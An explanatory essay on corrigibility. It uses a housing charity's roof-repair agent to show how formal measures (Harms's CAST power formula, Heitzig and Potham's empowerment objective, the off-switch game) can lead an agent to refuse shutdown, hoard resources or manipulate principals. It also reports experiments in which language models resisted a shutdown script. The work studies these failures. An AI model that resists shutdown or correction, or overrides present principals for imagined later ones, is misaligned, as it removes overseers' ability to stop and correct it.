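# Whether a corrigible agent should accept early shutdown when its resources could serve later principals

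## What is the conflict between stopping now and serving later principals?

Some AI safety researchers want artificial agents to be corrigible. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts by the people in charge of it, called its principals, to correct it, change it or switch it off. Over time, the principals may want different things or be replaced by other people. An agent that cares about serving whoever is in charge next month therefore seems to have a reason to disobey whoever tells it to stop today. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in June 2024 when he extended a formal measure of corrigibility from one moment to many, but he did not resolve it.

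Suppose a housing charity gives an agent £200,000 to manage the repair of ten roofs. By early March the contractors have finished four, two more are open under tarpaulins, and £110,000 remains. The charity's director then tells the agent to stop, without giving a reason. In April she may wish the work had gone on, or a new director may arrive who wants all ten roofs done and would have liked to have both the money and the agent that knew how to spend it. The agent can't help either of these later principals if it stops in March, but if it carries on for their sake, it disobeys the only person who has given it an order.

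A *later principal* is whoever holds the director's authority in April, whether that is the same person or someone else. *Early shutdown* means stopping on command while the agent could still be useful to later principals, which is what creates the conflict.

The word "principal" comes from the principal-agent problem in economics, as Harms explained in a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast. The problem is how to keep control over someone who acts on your behalf, and it gets worse as they grow more powerful than you. Harms compared a corrigible agent to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss and passes on facts the boss may have missed. He also insisted that being easy to shut down is only one part of corrigibility, since an agent might stop on request and still manipulate the person who asked.

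### The 2015 definition and its three steps

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the technical notion. Their corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
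4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

In this list, "the programmers" are a single group with a single will. The fourth requirement covers future changes to the system, but not changes in what the programmers want from one month to the next.

To study shutdown by itself, Soares and colleagues built a model in which an agent takes a first action, *a*₁, and the programmers then either press a shutdown button or don't. The agent makes an observation, *o*, that reveals what they did, and takes a second action, *a*₂, which may or may not be to shut down. A utility function *U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) scores the whole sequence. The agent works out its best second action for every possible observation, then chooses the first action with the highest expected score, given how likely that action makes each observation. It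 can therefore resist shutdown by using its first action to keep the button from being pressed, or its second to carry on after the button is pressed.

The designers must choose which utility function *U* to give the agent. Soares and colleagues wanted one under which the agent would prefer to shut down once the programmers press the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, prefer to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary task. They knew of no function that meets all these demands.

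Two features of the model matter for the roofs. First, Soares and colleagues don't trust the function that defines the agent's ordinary task, because it is only the programmers' first attempt at stating their own goals. They include the button because of that distrust, which extends naturally to an agent's opinions about what April's director will want. Second, the model ends with the agent's second action. Nobody gives orders after that, so stopping deprives no later principal of anything. The conflict arises only when there is a later principal to serve after the button is pressed.

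### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent with almost any goal achieves more of it by continuing to operate. Soares and colleagues take this point from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

A small calculation in the three-step model shows how the incentive works. Suppose that completing its task is worth 100 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0, and that the programmers will press the button with probability one half. If the agent minds its own business, it expects 50. Now suppose it can spend 10 units' worth of effort on distracting the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. It then expects 0.9 × 90, or 81, and so it distracts them. Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Interference pays whenever

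δ × (*v* − *c*) > *p* × χ,

where *p* is the chance that the button stays unpressed if the agent does nothing about it, δ is how much interference adds to that chance, χ is the cost of interfering, *v* is what carrying on is worth after paying that cost, and *c* is the value the agent places on being shut down. In the example the left side is 36 and the right side 5. The inequality has no term for fear of death or a wish to live. All it needs is a goal that the agent can serve better while running than while stopped.

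Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the argument. He sets out its informal version in three steps: staying in existence raises an agent's chance of reaching a wide range of goals, so agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. He argues that the second step doesn't follow from the first. An agent may have many goals at once, perhaps including respect for what people want, and something that helps with one goal can still be bad for the whole set.

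Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something foul he finds on a walk than leave it, but would rather drop it once his owner asks him to. An agent could likewise prefer to carry on until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also informative, because people seldom interrupt useful work without some cause for concern. Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threaten an existential catastrophe, but the point about mixed goals also applies to work on roofs.

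This reply works well for an agent with one person to respect. It works less well for an agent that counts later principals, because respect for what people want now then counts both for and against stopping. The agent learns from the director's order what she wants in March. How much it can infer about April is a separate question, to which formal models such as the off-switch game, which studies a machine unsure of its owner's preferences, are somewhat relevant.

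Some experimental evidence also bears on this conflict, though it concerns unfinished work more than survival. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models tested (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the figure to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply, and also when given a reason for the shutdown. This evidence comes from one task, with models from 2025 and no later principal, so it cannot show that any system reasons as the charity's agent might. It fits the calculation above,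 in which an assigned task is enough to make stopping look like a loss.

### A motive without self-interest

One might hope to remove the conflict by building an agent with no aims of its own. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes something close to this, a system whose one overriding aim is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Its self-preservation "serves only to maintain the principal's tool", and a shutdown command overrides it immediately.

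This works well when there is one principal at one time. The agent maintains itself because the principal needs it, and it loses that reason when the principal no longer does. But if the agent also considers April's director, it still has a reason to maintain itself, because the director may still need it. If the 100 in the calculation is the value of ten finished roofs to whoever runs the charity in April, the result is the same as before. Removing the agent's selfish aims therefore changes who benefits from its survival but doesn't weaken its incentive to survive.

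One of the examples that Potham and Harms wrote for training such agents shows the same motive in a harmless form. An agent notices that it uses more resources each day than it needs. Used resources can't be recovered, but the principal can always order more consumption later, so the agent plans to cut back to 80% of its usual rate. It could go as low as 45%, but that would make it sluggish and stupid, and so less useful to the principal. It asks the principal whether it has struck the right balance. Potham and Harms count this as corrigible, and it is hard to disagree. Yet an agent that applies the same reasoning to its own shutdown will conclude that a stop order wastes something its principals might want later.

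In a second example, which is closer to disobedience, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms class this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power. If the agent instead hid the cans in a cupboard in case next month's principal wanted them, that reason would no longer clearly apply, because the agent would be trying to empower a principal, just a later one. Their example of an order to draw cats gives a better reason to count this as a failure. There they treat spoken commands as part of the principal's power to correct the agent, so ignoring even one command takes some of that power away. By that standard, the agent that hides the cans disempowers today's principal for the sake of a later one. It isn't acting selfishly, so the dispute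 is only about whether it may ever do this.

### What a stop order takes away

"Shutdown" can cover three separate losses: the agent stops working, its resources go, or nobody can start it again. These need not come together.

In the mildest case, the agent stops and nothing else happens. Soares and colleagues describe a program on a single computer that suspends itself to disk and turns off the power. If the charity's agent does this, April's director can switch it back on and find £110,000 in the account. She will have lost only several weeks of work and suffered any damage the rain did to two open roofs in the meantime.

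The resources and the agent can be lost separately. When the project halts, the money might go back to the donor, or the contractors might keep their deposits. The money might also disappear while the agent is still running, because the principal orders the agent to spend it. And the charity might delete the agent or lose the only copy, in which case no later principal could restart it, however much money was left. April's director could therefore inherit either the agent or the budget without the other. Anyone arguing that the agent should refuse to stop has to identify which of these losses refusing would prevent, since a reason to protect the £110,000 is not yet a reason for the agent to keep running.

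Stopping is itself hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what should happen if the agent has begun constructing a building when the signal arrives. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down everything half-built would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. To build their model, they assumed a definition of safe shutdown and admitted that the assumption was unrealistic. The two open roofs present the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that takes one more day to have them covered may be shutting down responsibly, or it may be using the roofs as an excuse to keep running.

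### Who the later principal is

The term "later principals" also covers different cases. In April the charity may have the same director with the same values. Her March order is then strong evidence of what she will want in April, and if she regrets it, she will have learned something since or made a mistake in March. She also imposed the loss on herself.

Alternatively, the director may be the same person with new values. She may have cared most about the charity's reserves in March but care more about the tenants by April. Her earlier order still binds her, though she would no longer give it. This case is especially dangerous because the agent may have helped cause the change. An agent that expects to serve the April director has an opportunity to influence what she will want, and the second of the 2015 requirements forbids it to manipulate her.

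A successor is a different case because he did not give the order, and the trustees may even have hired him to reverse it. But he has no authority in March. People in office routinely close programmes that their successors would have liked to inherit, and employees who secretly kept those programmes running could not defend themselves by pointing to a manager who had not yet been appointed.

The agent's grounds for continuing depend on who the later principal will be. If she is the same woman who ordered the stop in March, the agent may know her habits and opinions well, but her order counts heavily against the prediction that she will thank it in April. The agent has much less to go on when the later principal is a successor whom nobody has yet chosen, and it may be able to infer very little from the March order about what he will want.

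## Why would counting later principals lead a corrigible agent to refuse shutdown?

An agent that maximises Harms's formal measure has the same reason to wait for April's director whether that director is the woman who gave the March order or a stranger, because the measure leaves out whatever the agent knows about what the director will want. Harms left this knowledge out on purpose to block a different danger, but the omission also gives the agent a reason to refuse shutdown.

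He published the measure in a series of essays. In the introduction, *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), he claimed that the measure handled the shutdown-button problem better than anything he had seen elsewhere, but warned that it was still lacking. He later added a note that the formalism had "failed catastrophically". A single subtracted term causes that failure. To find out whether the refusal also depends on that term, we build the measure up piece by piece.

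### Power at a single moment

Harms treats manipulating people as roughly the opposite of empowering them, so he first needs a measure of power. He says a person has power when their values shape the world through their actions. His example is Queen Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. She rates dishes on a scale from −100 to 100, giving pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and, by mistake, each of the others 5% of the time. The servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Alice therefore eats pizza on 64.5% of nights and cake or broccoli on 17.75% each, and her average dinner is worth 44.5 to her.

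Dinner might be just as good if Alice had no say in it, so to measure her power, Harms compares that figure with the dinner she would get if she ordered according to somebody else's tastes, drawn at random. Each dish is then equally likely to arrive, and the average is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3, by Alice's own ratings. Her power is the difference, about 31, or about 15% of the range from the worst possible rating to the best. If the servants always bring what she orders, her average dinner rises to 70 and her power to just over 56.

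Now suppose that the servants read Alice's face and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders. She eats pizza every night, yet Harms wants her power to come out as 0, since her orders do nothing. An earlier version of his measure compared her action with taking no action at all, and it missed this case. Servants could wait for her to do anything whatsoever, then give her what they had read in her face, and she would look powerful. The final version closes the gap by changing what the servants read:

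local power(*x*, *v*) = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)]

Here *x* is the environment, which is everything outside Alice that influences her and her dinner, including the agent's actions. Her values are *v*, and E is an average over chance. The outcome is *d* when Alice acts on her own values and *d*′ when she acts on random values *v*′. In both cases, anyone who can read her values directly reads *v*′. Harms describes this as asking whether the world would still look good if her action had been a mistake. The face-reading servants bring a dish to suit *v*′ in both cases, so Alice's power is 13.3 − 13.3 = 0.

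Alice's power is also 0 if the servants force her to ask for pizza regardless of what she wants, because her action then no longer depends on her values and the two averages are equal. An agent with this goal therefore gains nothing by rigging a shutdown button so that the principal can't press it, or can't help pressing it, since she could not use such a button to express what she wants.

### Why the prior is fixed

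The random values *v*′ come from a distribution that Harms calls *Q*. Harms rejects using the agent's best estimate of what Alice actually values as *Q*. If the agent knew her values exactly, the "random" values would be hers, the two averages would be equal, and Alice would count as having no power, however well her servants obeyed. An agent could then raise her power by making her harder to predict, for instance by scrambling her tastes, and Harms calls designing an AI to do that "a really bad idea".

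So he fixes the distribution *Q* in advance. It gives more weight to simpler sets of values, and nothing the agent learns about Alice changes it. He admits the preference for simplicity is somewhat arbitrary. Fixing *Q* protects Alice because the agent can't change it and so has no reason to try.

He then averages local power over *Q* and calls the result *power*. Alice's actual tastes no longer affect the measure. By this standard, a good servant is one who could carry out the orders of any queen who might be sitting there. The standard is attractive for a servant facing one queen on one evening, but it gives rise to the problem with later principals.

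### From power to corrigibility

An agent's *policy* is its rule for what to do in every situation. Harms defines the *empowerment* of a policy as the principal's expected power under that policy, minus her expected power under the *null policy* of doing nothing. Empowerment alone would be a dangerous goal, because an agent could increase the principal's power by remaking her into a person who gives clearer orders, and the measure includes no penalty for doing so.

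Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a similarity factor. It compares the values the principal is likely to have under the agent's policy with those she would be likely to have if the agent did nothing. The factor is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they come apart:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Unlike the power factor, the similarity factor uses the agent's real beliefs about the principal, because it has to protect the values she really has. Harms multiplied power by similarity instead of adding them because he had no principled way to say how much change in a person's values is worth 15 units of empowerment. With made-up numbers, a policy that adds 30 units of power and leaves the principal's values unchanged scores 30, while one that adds 50 but cuts similarity to 0.4 scores 20.

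Harms acknowledges that this factor is crude. It penalises an agent for talking to someone about the history of philosophy, which may change her values in a way she would welcome. It also penalises the agent for protecting her from other people's manipulation, since she would have been manipulated had the agent done nothing. Harms offered the formula as a starting point and warned that it was "assuredly wrong".

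### What happens with only one order

Harms applies the measure to the three-step model from Soares and colleagues. He treats the policy as an early action plus a lookup table that gives a late action for each thing the principal might do in between.

An agent that is almost certain its principal wants it to shut down will still keep running until she says so. Power is an average over *Q*, so the agent's certainty about her wishes doesn't affect it, and an agent that has already stopped can't respond to any order. If *Q* assigns a 10% probability to wanting a shutdown, stopping early suits a tenth of the possible principals, while waiting to be told and then obeying suits all of them. The agent uses its early action to protect her values, help her express them and prepare to carry out whatever she asks. When she does ask it to shut down, it obeys, because that is how the lookup table serves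 the principals who would give that order.

This improves on the 2015 model, in which the agent could gain by preventing or causing the button press. In Harms's version, stopping and carrying on are both orders, and the agent gains nothing by receiving one rather than the other. If the agent at the housing charity learned from the director's emails in early March that she meant to end the project, it would keep the contractors working until she told it to stop, and then it would stop.

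Harms calls this a victory but immediately qualifies the claim, because the agent in the example does nothing useful before the order arrives except prepare for it. People want a machine that works when given one instruction and stops when given another. The principal must therefore act at least twice, and she may change her mind in between.

### The average over time slices

To handle this, Harms divides the principal into *time slices*. Each slice is the principal at one step of time, with the values and the action of that step. There is still only one domain, shared by all of them, because people can care about the past and the future as well as the present. He calculates empowerment and similarity separately for each slice *t*, treating what all the other slices want and do as part of that slice's environment. Then he averages over all *T* slices:

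average corrigibility = (1/*T*) × Σ (empowermentₜ × similarityₜ)

Every slice gets the same weight. Harms calls this "the simple thing", then mostly gives reasons to dislike it.

One consequence is that orders never lapse. If the principal once told the agent to turn everything within reach into paperclips, the time slice of the principal that gave the order counts forever, however often later slices say they have changed their minds. Harms isn't sure whether this is good or bad, because it would also stop a principal with a brain tumour from undoing a sensible earlier order.

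The average gives the agent a reason to refuse a shutdown order, because stopping early may disempower all the later slices by depriving them of "a powerful, obedient agent". Harms adds that one can easily imagine the agent refusing to use up resources in case later slices want them. Evidence about what the later slices will want doesn't change this, because the agent treats each one as someone whose values could be anything. Our director could state in writing in March, with the trustees as witnesses, that she'll be glad of the shutdown in April, and the agent would still save the £110,000 for an April director drawn at random from *Q*.

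The similarity factor also fails over long periods. If the agent had done nothing, its principals would presumably have replaced it with a working one, which might have changed their values over the years. The factor rewards the real agent for keeping their values close to what they would have become, so the agent has an incentive to brainwash them in the same way.

The formula's similarity factor, which should deter manipulation, can reward it when the agent has decided to override a principal, though Harms doesn't mention this. With one slice, the agent never picks a policy with negative empowerment, since doing nothing scores 0. With many slices, it may leave one worse off for the sake of the rest. Suppose that slice's empowerment is −20. If the agent also changes the slice's values enough to halve similarity, the product rises to −10, which counts as an improvement.

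Harms concluded that he had made a mistake somewhere, and suggested putting much more weight on the present. His own intuitions about corrigibility may already exclude averaging over time slices, which involves quite a lot of long-term planning and balancing the concerns of several stakeholders. When Potham and Harms wrote training examples in 2025, they replaced the word "corrigibility" with an invented one, "anapartistic", because language models had picked up distracting associations with the original, and they listed both of these among them.

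### An example with ten slices

Harms argued for refusal informally and cautiously, saying it is "less clear" that early shutdown is correct when many steps remain. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong the pressure to refuse can get, though it reduces his measure to counting.

Each slice scores 1 if the agent carries out its order and 0 if not. Under *Q*, each later slice has a 10% chance of ordering a shutdown and a 90% chance of ordering something else. Shutdown is final, so every slice after it scores 0. The present slice has just ordered the agent to shut down.

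If the agent obeys the shutdown order, it scores 1 for the present slice and nothing afterwards, whereas refusing scores 0 for the present slice but lets it serve later ones. If there is only one later slice, the agent will obey that slice, because there is nobody left to serve after it. Refusing then also scores 1, so the two choices tie.

With two later slices, refusing wins by 1.9 to 1. The last slice gets its way for certain, and the one before it gets its way unless it asks for a shutdown. With nine later slices, making ten in all, the agent expects 8 × 0.9 + 1, or 8.2, from refusing and still only 1 from obeying. In general, with *n* later slices and a chance *p* that each orders a shutdown, refusing scores

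1 + (1 − *p*)(*n* − 1).

This exceeds 1 whenever there are at least two later slices and any chance that they will want something other than a shutdown. Even if *p* is 90%, refusing scores 1.8 and obeying scores 1 when nine slices are still to come. Perhaps the most uncomfortable part is that the agent still carries out every order that leaves it running and refuses only to shut down.

The example arguably undercounts obedience, because a later slice that would have ordered a shutdown anyway has presumably lost nothing if the agent is already off. Crediting obedience for those slices breaks the tie in its favour when there is one later slice, by 1.1 to 1, but with nine, refusing still wins by about 8.2 to 1.9. If each of the nine were 90% likely to want the agent off, obeying would score 9.1 and refusing about 8.2, so an agent that could learn this about its future principals would have reason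 to obey. Harms's agent can't learn it, because *Q* stays at 10% whatever the evidence. How an agent should behave when evidence can reduce its uncertainty is a separate problem.

Counting earlier slices as well strengthens the case for refusing. Suppose that in February the director ordered the agent to finish all ten roofs. Stopping in March would frustrate that order, so with February and just one later slice counted, refusing scores 2 and obeying scores 1. The director's past and future selves then outvote her March self, even though only her March self is present.

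The simple example starts after the order has arrived, but Harms's full measure scores whole policies in advance, and it uses two different probabilities for the same order. When it scores the present slice, the probability of a shutdown order comes from *Q*. When it scores a later slice, the present slice's order counts as part of the environment, so its probability comes from the agent's real beliefs. A policy of obeying serves the later slice only if the order never comes, so it scores lower the more strongly the agent expects its director to order a shutdown. Suppose there is one later slice, and the order has a probability of 10% under *Q* but 50% under the agent's real beliefs. Obeying scores 1 for the present slice and 0.5 for the later one, while refusing scores 0.9 and 1. Refusing wins by 1.9 to 1.5, where the simple example had a tie. If the agent really expects the order with a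 probability of only 5%, obeying wins by 1.95 to 1.9.

### The retraction

In 2025, Harms withdrew the formalism because of an error in his definition of power, which he found while working through a toy problem that a reader had asked him about. The error is in the definition's minus sign and has no obvious connection to time.

The subtracted term was meant to set a baseline, so that someone whose actions had no effect would have zero power. Harms had expected it to cause no problems, but an agent can raise the result of the formula by making that term smaller. The two terms describe different situations, and a sufficiently capable agent can tell them apart. In the subtracted term, Alice's action always comes from the same values that the agent reads in her face. In the other term, her action comes from her own values while the agent reads random ones, so her action and the values it reads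 usually disagree.

The highest-scoring agent therefore checks whether her order fits her values. It obeys her perfectly if the order doesn't fit, but if it does, the agent makes the world as bad as it can by the standards of as many possible principals as it can. Real people usually act on their values, so after deployment the agent would usually find that the order fits. Harms notes that an easy way to ruin things would be to become incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

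To illustrate this with Alice's table, suppose she always orders her favourite, and add a fourth dish, gruel, which every possible queen rates at −100 and never orders. Obedient servants bring what she orders. Face-reading servants bring the favourite they see in her expression. Treacherous servants bring gruel if her order matches her expression, and otherwise bring what she ordered.

In the part of the formula with random values, Alice's order matches her expression one time in three. The treacherous servants give her gruel when there is a match and pizza otherwise, for an average of 20. In the subtracted part there is always a match, so the average is −100. Her power is therefore 20 − (−100), or 120, far above the 66.7 she gets from obedient servants. But the actual Alice's order always matches her expression, so she eats gruel every night.

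The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because the servants never touch her tastes. Harms raised a related worry in 2024, that an agent could increase power by ensuring that the worlds that suit each set of values rate badly under the others, but he wasn't sure how worried to be. He also advised against using his equations to train anything, and thought that imitating carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour would be safer. After finding the flaw, he recommended discarding the formalism, except as a cautionary tale, and advised extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to reflect human values. He still thinks corrigibility is a promising target. He says no other researcher at his institute had seriously checked the mathematics.

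### Does the refusal survive the repair?

Harms considered two ways to patch the definition before advising against both. The simpler one drops the subtracted term and maximises E[*v*(*d*)] by itself. The other keeps a subtraction but draws a third set of random values, *v**, for the agent to read in the subtracted part. The action and the visible values are then unrelated on both sides of the minus sign, so checking whether they match no longer tells the agent which side it is on. Applied to Alice and her gruel, the three definitions give these scores:

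| Servants | Original measure | Subtracted term dropped | Third set of values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 66.7 | 80 | 66.7 |
| Face-reading | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Treacherous | 120 | 20 | 44.4 |

Both repairs rank the obedient servants highest, at least in this small case. Harms was still unhappy with the second repair because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and doesn't seem to capture what power means.

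Neither repair helps the director who wants her agent to stop. The ten-slice example already omits the subtracted term and scores each slice only by whether the agent carries out its order, and refusing still beats obeying by 8.2 to 1. Under the second repair, an active and obedient agent gives a later Alice 66.7 units of power and an inactive one gives her none, so adding up the slices still favours staying on. The refusal comes from counting all slices equally, treating shutdown as final, and ignoring evidence about what later slices will want, and Harms's repairs change none of these.

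Even if later principals can partly manage without the agent, it will refuse shutdown if enough slices are still to come. Without the subtracted term, a slice can score well with the agent off, as long as the world happens to suit it. Suppose each later slice gets half of what it wants when the agent is off. Obeying then scores 1.5 against 1 for refusing with one later slice, and 2 against 1.95 with two. Refusing wins from three onwards, and with nine it leads by about 8.3 to 5.5. The number of slices needed depends on how useful the agent is.

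Dropping the subtracted term may even give the agent a new motive to hold on to resources. Harms notes that this simpler repair gives the agent more reason to satisfy typical values when the principal's action doesn't clearly reveal her own. If most possible principals would want the agent to gather power on their behalf, and its instructions are ambiguous, it might gather power until somebody clears up the ambiguity. The agent would still have a reason to help people express themselves clearly, but the possibility worried Harms.

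If a reserve of money makes every outcome 10 points better by anyone's standards, whatever they order, it raises both averages in the original measure by 10. That measure subtracts one average from the other, so the reserve adds nothing. Without the subtracted term, it adds 10. An agent using the original measure would therefore hoard only what makes it better at carrying out later orders, while the repaired agent would also hoard what nearly everyone likes to have.

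Later principals also make the ambiguity last longer. Harms describes a principal who has been unclear but can presumably clarify. In March, April's director hasn't given any instructions yet, and when she does, May's director still won't have given any. An agent that waits for clarity from every principal it counts will have a reason to hold the £110,000 for as long as the charity will have future directors.

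### A separate measure with a similar result

All of this could still be peculiar to Harms's setup, so it is useful to compare a measure with a different design. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define human power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and have a robot increase it over the long run. Their formula subtracts no baseline and has no similarity factor but, as in Harms's setup, their robot forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have.

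Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world that someone might want to reach. The robot estimates the person's chance of reaching each goal, discounted for delay. It raises each chance to a power ζ greater than 1, adds the results, and takes the logarithm to base 2. With ζ set to 2, as they suggest, someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has one bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results, has none. The exponent therefore makes the robot prefer giving people options they can count on.

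The robot combines power over time by adding up a penalty for each step, which is larger when people have less power. With one human and the simplest parameter settings, the penalty is 1 for a step with no bits of power, ½ for one bit and ¼ for two. Suppose the robot's help raises a person's power from one bit to two, and ignore discounting over ten steps. The penalties total 2.5 if the robot runs throughout, 2.75 if the person pauses it for a single step, and 4.75 if she destroys it after the first step. Destroying the robot therefore adds nine times as much to the total as pausing it, because her power stays at one bit for every remaining step.

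A button also gives the person an option she would otherwise lack, and the robot counts that as power. Heitzig and Potham analyse the trade-off in a model with one human, a pause button that she can switch on and off, and a destroy button. The robot may disable either one. It assumes she will pause it with some fixed probability whenever she can, and destroy it with another. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It also disables the pause button if it thinks she is too likely to press either button, or if its help makes too much difference to her. Heitzig and Potham (2025) reached much the same result in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and added that the robot would enable the destroy button only if it thought she was very unlikely to use it.

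So the later-principal problem remains without the minus sign, and it also appears in a measure that never had Harms's minus sign. The result also narrows the problem, because this robot usually accepts being paused and objects mainly to permanent shutdown. The ten-slice example depends on permanence as well. If any later slice could restart the agent without any loss, obeying would satisfy all ten slices and refusing only nine. A charity is much better off if its agent suspends itself to disk than if the agent deletes its only copy.

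Some of the robot's caution about permanent steps looks sensible. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time gives an order that can't be reversed. The robot ignores the future and cares only about her present ability to get what she wants. On a scale from 0 to 1, that ability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it first asks her to confirm. A second confirmation lowers the figure slightly because she may slip while confirming, so the robot asks once and then obeys. By most people's standards, a robot behaves well if it asks whether the director really means to delete the only copy, but not if it has disconnected the button.

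The evidence for the button result is limited, because it comes from a stylised model and Heitzig and Potham describe their propositions as somewhat informal. Their 2025 simulation tested whether a robot would learn to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a human. The robot did so in all five training runs, but it had no off switch, so the simulation did not test whether it would protect one.

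Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to protect its own existence. They write that it isn't clear whether its refusals to be destroyed or even paused are undesirable, since it refuses only when this increases human power according to the measure. But the robot estimates that increase by using its own model of the world to compare a person's power with and without its help. In the button model, the person's decision to press the button doesn't count as evidence that this world model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn that faulty training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and so "wishful thinking". A robot that overrated its own usefulness for this reason would be more likely to disable the pause button, and its owners would lose the easiest way to correct it.

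## Does uncertainty about preferences favour stopping or carrying on?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue that a robot unsure of its owner's preferences has a reason to let her switch it off. In their model, her decision to press the button is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot learns nothing from that decision. The off-switch argument works well for one owner and one decision, but it can favour refusing shutdown when there is a later principal.

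### Why waiting is worth at least as much

The robot is considering an action but doesn't know *U*, the action's value to its owner. She knows *U* but can't write her preferences down for the robot. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The robot's only goal is her benefit, so they share a single score.

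Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. A person who judges correctly always gets whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That is never less than *U*, so on average waiting is worth at least as much as acting. It is also never less than 0, so waiting is worth at least as much as switching off:

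E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether *U* is above or below zero. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good should wait, though waiting only raises its expected payoff from 9.8 to 9.9.

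The robot gains from waiting only if it believes the human's choice depends on what the action is worth to her. If it thinks she presses the switch half the time regardless, waiting is worth 1, the average of the 2 from acting and the 0 from being off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about its plans.

For the housing charity, this is a good argument for stopping in March. The agent may have been fairly confident that the director wanted all ten roofs done, but her order is evidence that it was wrong, and an agent that wants what she wants has no reason to resist.

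### How often the person may be wrong

People sometimes press the wrong button. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief the robot might have and any rate of human error. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability ε whatever the action is worth, waiting in the example is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

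The value of deferring to the owner falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when she errs 40% of the time. Above that rate, the robot does better by bypassing her. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, this threshold equals the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. A robot that is 95% sure of its best guess would therefore bypass an owner who errs 6% of the time.

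Whether uncertainty favours stopping depends partly on how well the person at the switch reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Their own model of human error assumes a more reliable person, an owner who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. They assume instead that people reason as well as their limited abilities allow, and prove that a robot will stay under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

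Designers might respond by making the robot more uncertain about preferences than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When the agent's model is wrong

A robot can be persuaded to correct a mistake only if its uncertainty includes the possibility of that mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where it doesn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's case, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that makes it score the −50 outcome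 as +54.

The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 either way, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can't make up this loss with any strategy, because no outcome in the game is worth more than 2.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as evidence about which outcome it faces and prefers to carry on in both. Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop on command. The human can now ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This still fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", since people need the button most when the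 designers have got something else wrong.

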